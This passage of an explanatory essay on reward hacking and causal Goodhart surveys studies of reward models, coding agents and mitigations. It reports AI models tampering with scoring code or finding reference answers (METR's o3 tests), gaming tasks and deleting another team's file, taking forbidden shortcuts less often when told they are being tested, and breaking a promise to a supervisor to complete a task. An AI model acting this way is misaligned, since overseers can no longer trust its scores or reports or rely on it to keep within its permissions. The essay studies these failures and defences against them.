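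Preference data is observational with respect to the separate qualities of a response, because the company intervened only on which whole texts each person saw. Nobody made a response longer while keeping its content fixed. Length, accuracy and tone came together in whatever combinations the language model produced, so a reward model that credits the wrong quality may predict the recorded choices almost as well as one that credits the right quality.

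Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the conditions for reading preference data causally. Two matter most here. Every combination of relevant qualities must occur in the data, and the people who judge one kind of response must not differ systematically from those who judge another. The second condition often fails because users write their own prompts. For instance, medical experts ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model trained on their choices could easily score jargon highly in answers for everyone else.

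### When the correlations change

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much a correlation between qualities matters. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that grades responses for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and used it to decide which response in each pair should win. The reward models saw the texts and the winners, but not the grades. The training sets differed in how strongly the two qualities correlated. The test data either kept the training correlation or made it negative:

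| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A coin toss would score 50%. In the full UltraFeedback dataset the correlation is 0.63, so the row for 0.6 is close to ordinary practice. A developer who tested that model only on data like its training data would see a score of 67.8% and have little reason to worry.

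The correlation in training doesn't explain the whole gap. In the first row, where that correlation is 0, accuracy is still 4.8 points lower on the negatively correlated cases. Those cases are probably harder because a response that does well on one quality tends to do badly on the other, which makes the choices closer. Raising the training correlation from 0 to 0.6 lowers accuracy by another 4.8 points. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the problem as statistically difficult but not impossible, because every combination of the two qualities still occurs and enough data would in principle separate their effects.

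Their other experiment examines how labellers' aims affect reward models, using a dataset in which some prompts ask for help and others try to draw out harmful behaviour. In the original data, labellers judged the requests for help by helpfulness and the rest by harmlessness. An extended version adds artificial labels for the missing combinations, so the experiment could vary how often a labeller's aim matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched, all three reward models tested were less than 55% accurate on mismatched cases, such as a harmful request judged by helpfulness. Accuracy on these cases rose as the aim and prompt type matched less often. The models had this difficulty even though they were given the labeller's aim with each label, information a company would usually lack.

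In both experiments, reward models scored responses inaccurately after a correlation changed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not train a chatbot to maximize these models' scores, so the results establish the designer's part of the failure, a flawed reward model, but not how far an agent would exploit it. Such exploitation could look like Gao and colleagues' example, in which answers grow longer without getting better.

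### Coding agents and their tests

For programming tasks, developers can often do without a reward model. Wang and colleagues describe training in which the reward comes from automatic checks, such as unit tests, small programs that run the new code and compare its output with the expected result. Code can pass its tests because it is good or for other reasons, so the diagram is again G → M ← W.

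Passing tests is an imperfect sign of good code, even when nobody tampers with the tests. OpenAI points out that the tests in open-source projects were often written to check one specific change, and can reject other correct solutions. They can also accept bad ones. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests in a standard benchmark. The maintainers also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. After adjusting for that figure, METR found that roughly half of the test-passing AI patches would not have been accepted. The reasons ranged from poor style to not fixing the problem.

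So passing the tests meant less when the code came from an AI system. This doesn't demonstrate causal Goodhart, because the agents may just have been worse at things the tests don't measure. METR also cautions that the agents had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a clearer case, from tests of OpenAI's o3 before its release. On some tasks, o3 altered the code that scored its work, or found the reference answer that the scorer would use. METR detected such behaviour in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second set, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring function there. On one task in the second set, o3 did it in every run.

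This was the designer's error. An agent that had mistaken seeing for doing would believe that a better score made its program better. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans fitted the user's intention, it said no every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. o3 had apparently learned that tampering raises a score, which was true. METR did not use its scores to reward o3, so o3 must have learned this in earlier training, presumably on similar tasks whose designers had also left a way for tampering to raise the reward.

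On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its actions did fit the user's intention, so it may have misunderstood what people wanted. That would be a different mistake from misjudging what causes what. The word "error" may also be unfair to the designers, who know that passing a test doesn't make code good. METR had tried to make its tasks robust to cheating, but the designers didn't have a complete list of the ways a capable agent could affect the score.

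Manheim's prediction was more accurate about why failures would occur than about when. These failures appeared in tests before release, and Ashton's appeared in a toy world. The reasoning still applies because Manheim expected trouble when people stop choosing the agent's actions, and a coding agent that can edit any file it can reach chooses its own actions even during a test.

More recent models differ widely in how often they do this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, whose test puts each model through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

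A low rate of forbidden shortcuts can depend on what the model infers about its situation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 normally took a forbidden shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began by mentioning that the test environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line changed the rate only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single environment, and peralice calls the work tentative. Still, if Fable 5.2 took the shortcut merely because it mistook a high score for good work, there is no obvious reason why mentioning the benchmark would change its behaviour.

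## Can the failure be measured and prevented?

A developer who compares a reward model's average scores for long and short answers is only observing length, so they may find a bias towards long answers where there is none. In the chatbot example, 80% of long answers are informative, compared with 20% of short ones. A reward model that gave informative answers 1 point and all others 0 would average 0.8 for long answers and 0.2 for short ones, even though it took no account of length.

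### Measuring what a reward model responds to

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, replace the comparison with an intervention. Let R be the score and let W be 1 if a response has some attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The naive method estimates

E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0]

whereas the effect of the attribute is

E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))]

where Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same response that differ only in the attribute. A dataset contains just one of the two versions, so Reber and colleagues have a language model, GPT-4o, write the other. They tell it to make the response longer, for example, and to change nothing else.

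GPT-4o doesn't fully comply, because it nearly always corrects typos as well. To see how much this matters, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated the effect of the initial vowel on the score, which should be about zero. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the two scores suggests that an initial vowel lowers a review's score by 2 points.

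RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) solves this by rewriting the rewrite and comparing the scores of the two rewrites, leaving out the original's score. When GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with a vowel again, the score was still −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero. As the share of misspelt words increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

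This cancellation rests on two assumptions. The unintended changes must follow the same distribution whether the rewriter adds the attribute or removes it. Their effect on the score must also add to other effects, so that a typo lowers the score of a long answer by as much as it lowers the score of a short one. The first assumption is less plausible for length, since a model may well add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. This is the old problem of what do(x) means when there are several ways to set x. Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable, and use the wording of the instruction to specify the intervention as clearly as they can.

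For several leading reward models, the naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than RATE's. Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. Their scores for eight randomly sampled answers to questions from an internet forum illustrate how the artifact can arise. On average, the longer version scores 0.019 higher with a single rewrite, but only 0.002 higher with a double rewrite. One answer was carelessly typed and mostly in lower case. Lengthening it raised its score by 0.038, and shortening it again lowered the score by only 0.007, so most of the gain came from tidying it up.

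Eight answers are too few to settle the matter. Even a small effect of length could cause trouble, because adding words is easy and a language model might do so to exploit the effect. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that RATE measures a reward model in isolation and doesn't predict how a language model trained on that reward model will behave.

### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

Researchers can also intervene on the model being optimized. A model that pursues its developers' intentions and one that pursues a high score behave identically as long as the score rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends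 causally on these beliefs.

Højmark and colleagues train the model further on invented documents, such as news articles, that treat the grader's preference as a fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would be simpler, but the model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. One set of documents isn't enough to show why a model's behaviour changed. Suppose a model starts writing loops in a certain style after training on documents in which the grader prefers that style. It might be trying to please the grader, but it might also have inferred that users like the style, or it might be using the style just because the documents mentioned it.

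They therefore train two copies of the model on opposite claims. One copy learns that the grader prefers style f and the developer prefers the alternative, and the other copy learns the reverse. The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the measure as

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the developer prefers it

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. As with double rewriting, side effects that both copies share cancel out.

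Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't complete its task without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. On questions of coding style, the gap also tended to grow over the training run, while gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

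Some evidence suggests that the method measures what it should. It gave an average gap of 86 points for an open model that Redwood Research had trained to game its tests, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The o3 results don't show how the released version would behave, since the checkpoints had no safety training. They do suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model aim for the proxy itself, which gives it a reason to look for ways to raise the proxy without advancing the goal.

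### Reward models that ignore the wrong features

One way to prevent the failure is to build a better proxy. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) want a reward model whose score would stay the same if a spurious feature, such as length, were different. Checking this directly would require pairs of responses that differ only in that feature, so they aim for a weaker condition, that the scores be statistically independent of the feature. They group the training responses by the feature and add a penalty that grows with the difference between the groups' scores.

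One experiment added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. After training with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 of its sampled answers for 92.67% of test prompts. The penalty reduced that share to 62.64%, and a variant that applied the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses reduced it to 19.78%.

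The causal diagram probably explains why the variant did better. The reward model that scores only informativeness ignores length, but its scores still aren't independent of length, because informativeness influences length as well as quality. The penalty would therefore push that model away from the right scores. In the experiment, the phrase was likewise added mostly to the better responses. But it was assigned at random within the preferred responses and within the rejected ones, so a good reward model's scores would be independent of it within each group. The variant isn't always better. On a set of film reviews, it cut the trained language model's average accuracy from about 74% to 58% for reviews that mentioned the spurious concept, while the simple penalty raised it to 88%.

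Both versions work only on features that someone has thought to name. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this with CausalRM, a system that splits a reward model's internal representation of a response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part and computes the score from the causal part alone. A second predictor guesses people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the split to make those guesses fail. The two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the original representation.

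On dialogue datasets unlike its training data, CausalRM picked the preferred response 62.3% of the time, compared with 59.7% for a standard reward model. When Yang and colleagues added a stock phrase mostly to the preferred responses in the training data, accuracy on test data from the same source fell by 11.4 points for the standard model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. Language models trained with CausalRM also solved more mathematics problems.

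These are useful gains, but the labels "causal" and "non-causal" describe the intended split, which training may not achieve. Training puts whatever predicts preferences into the causal part, and that can include spurious features that predict them very well. Separating causes from correlates requires assumptions or interventions, which is why Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call for interventional preference data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a way to produce something similar by having a language model rewrite answers so that one relevant quality gets worse and the rest changes as little as possible. These rewrites are also imperfect, so they may introduce the kind of unintended changes that RATE has to cancel.

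### Staying close to checked behaviour

Another approach is to keep a flawed proxy but limit how far the policy can move from a base policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r. In its traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the goal is short commutes. With human drivers, faster traffic usually means shorter commutes. But a policy trained to maximize average speed learned to stop cars on the on-ramps, which kept the highway clear and left those cars waiting indefinitely.

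They prove a lower bound on the true improvement over the base policy. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

Here χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. It is 0 if they are identical, 1 if the new policy keeps to a representative half of what the base policy does, and 4 if it keeps to a fifth. If r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the goal must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 when χ² = 1. When χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the goal may have fallen.

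Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty based on χ² from the proxy reward during training. The table gives the true reward in four of their environments (higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands):

| | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
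| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

The penalty prevented the collapse every time. It works by keeping optimization close to selection among things the base policy already does. The pandemic figures show the drawback, since the best policy there was apparently too far from the base policy for training to reach under the penalty. The results are also for whichever penalty strength worked best, and a developer who can't observe the true reward would have to guess that strength.

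The penalty's effect depends on what it compares. Chatbot developers usually penalize differences in the choice of action. In the glucose simulation, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty captures this drift because it compares the situations that policies reach. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

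Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee weak in the worst case. They train the policy against the worst true reward compatible with the correlation, which improves its worst-case results. But neither method can guarantee anything in situations the base policy never reaches, because a correlation measured under that policy doesn't limit the true reward there.

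### Has the bias gone or moved?

In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues report a different problem with correcting a proxy. They trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted points for each word fragment in an answer. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 fragments to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, though its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Training without the length penalty had none of these side effects, so the penalty caused them.

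Lamparth and colleagues argue that the pressure to exploit the reward model moved from length to confidence. This is plausible, because hedging takes words and reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores. But the experiment doesn't establish that overconfidence made the answers less accurate. Shorter answers may have left less room to work out the facts.

Developers usually test a correction on an audit dataset, a fixed collection of prompts and answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a dataset can show whether the correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature, or went too far. This holds even if the score uses the true reward of every answer in the dataset. Their proof keeps the dataset, the reward model and the correction fixed, and varies only the language model at the start of training.

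A hypothetical example shows why the starting model matters. At the optimum of the usual training objective, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(score/β) and then rescaled, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose β is 1 and the corrected reward model still gives confident-sounding answers an extra point. A model that sounded confident in half its answers will do so in 73% of them after training, while one that sounded confident in 1% will do so in less than 3%. The audit dataset is the same for both, so the developer cannot use any score computed on it to tell which case applies.

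The developer can distinguish the outcomes by training one policy on the original reward model and another on the corrected one, then comparing their outputs. If the goal has improved and no other spurious feature has changed, the correction worked. If the goal has worsened and another spurious feature has changed, the bias has moved. If the goal has worsened and nothing else has changed, the correction went too far. The proof is short because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these differences. In Pearl's terms, the developer carries out the intervention in this test instead of trying to predict its effect from observations, as in an audit.

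Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods, and none came with the evidence needed to show that a bias had gone. Twelve were reported to improve the trained policy, but too few other features were tracked to rule out that the bias had moved. Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction for length. Across all answers, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference in either direction. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), another correction raised one reward model's length correlation on unfamiliar data from 0.369 to 0.441. The correction that Lamparth and colleagues retested still improved results for four of the five reward models,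 so a correction can be worth making even if it is incomplete.

The recommended test takes fairly little compute, since best-of-n sampling or a short training run is enough. It requires a way to measure the goal on the new outputs and a list of features to watch. Lamparth and colleagues suggest at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but a bias could still move to a feature that isn't on the list.

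### How much causal knowledge does prevention need?

In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim doubts that caution can prevent causal Goodhart, because an AI system told to limit its impact must predict that impact, and will do so with the same causal model that produced its plan. If the model has no arrow from birds to pests, killing the birds will look effective and harmless. Human reviewers who don't know about that link won't notice the problem either, and the damage may take a long time to appear.

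This argument applies only partly to Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, which needs no causal model because it relies on running the policy to measure how far it has moved. But that helps only where a trial run is safe, as in a simulator.

Manheim also claims that inferring causal structure is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. When a commenter asked in what sense this was true, Manheim cited a paper but noted that computational complexity was outside their expertise. Even if the claim is right, it concerns the hardest cases, and a developer may not need the whole causal structure. For example, Reber and colleagues could estimate the effect of one attribute without listing the confounders.

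Another commenter replied that a well-designed AI would know about causal Goodhart and act conservatively when the risk was high. Manheim allowed that an AI might manage this by identifying areas where it doesn't understand the causes and taking extra care there. Another suggestion was that the AI should explain how its plan will affect the proxy. For example, if the goal is happiness and the proxy is the score on an online questionnaire, someone could easily reject a plan to hack the questionnaire, even without understanding how the hack works.

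Manheim objected that people often don't understand the domain well enough to judge such an explanation. In Manheim's example, someone asks an AI for a glass of water. The AI knows that water comes in two forms, ordinary and heavy, and supplies equal amounts of each. An honest explanation would mention both, but a person who didn't know that drinking so much heavy water is dangerous would have no reason to object.
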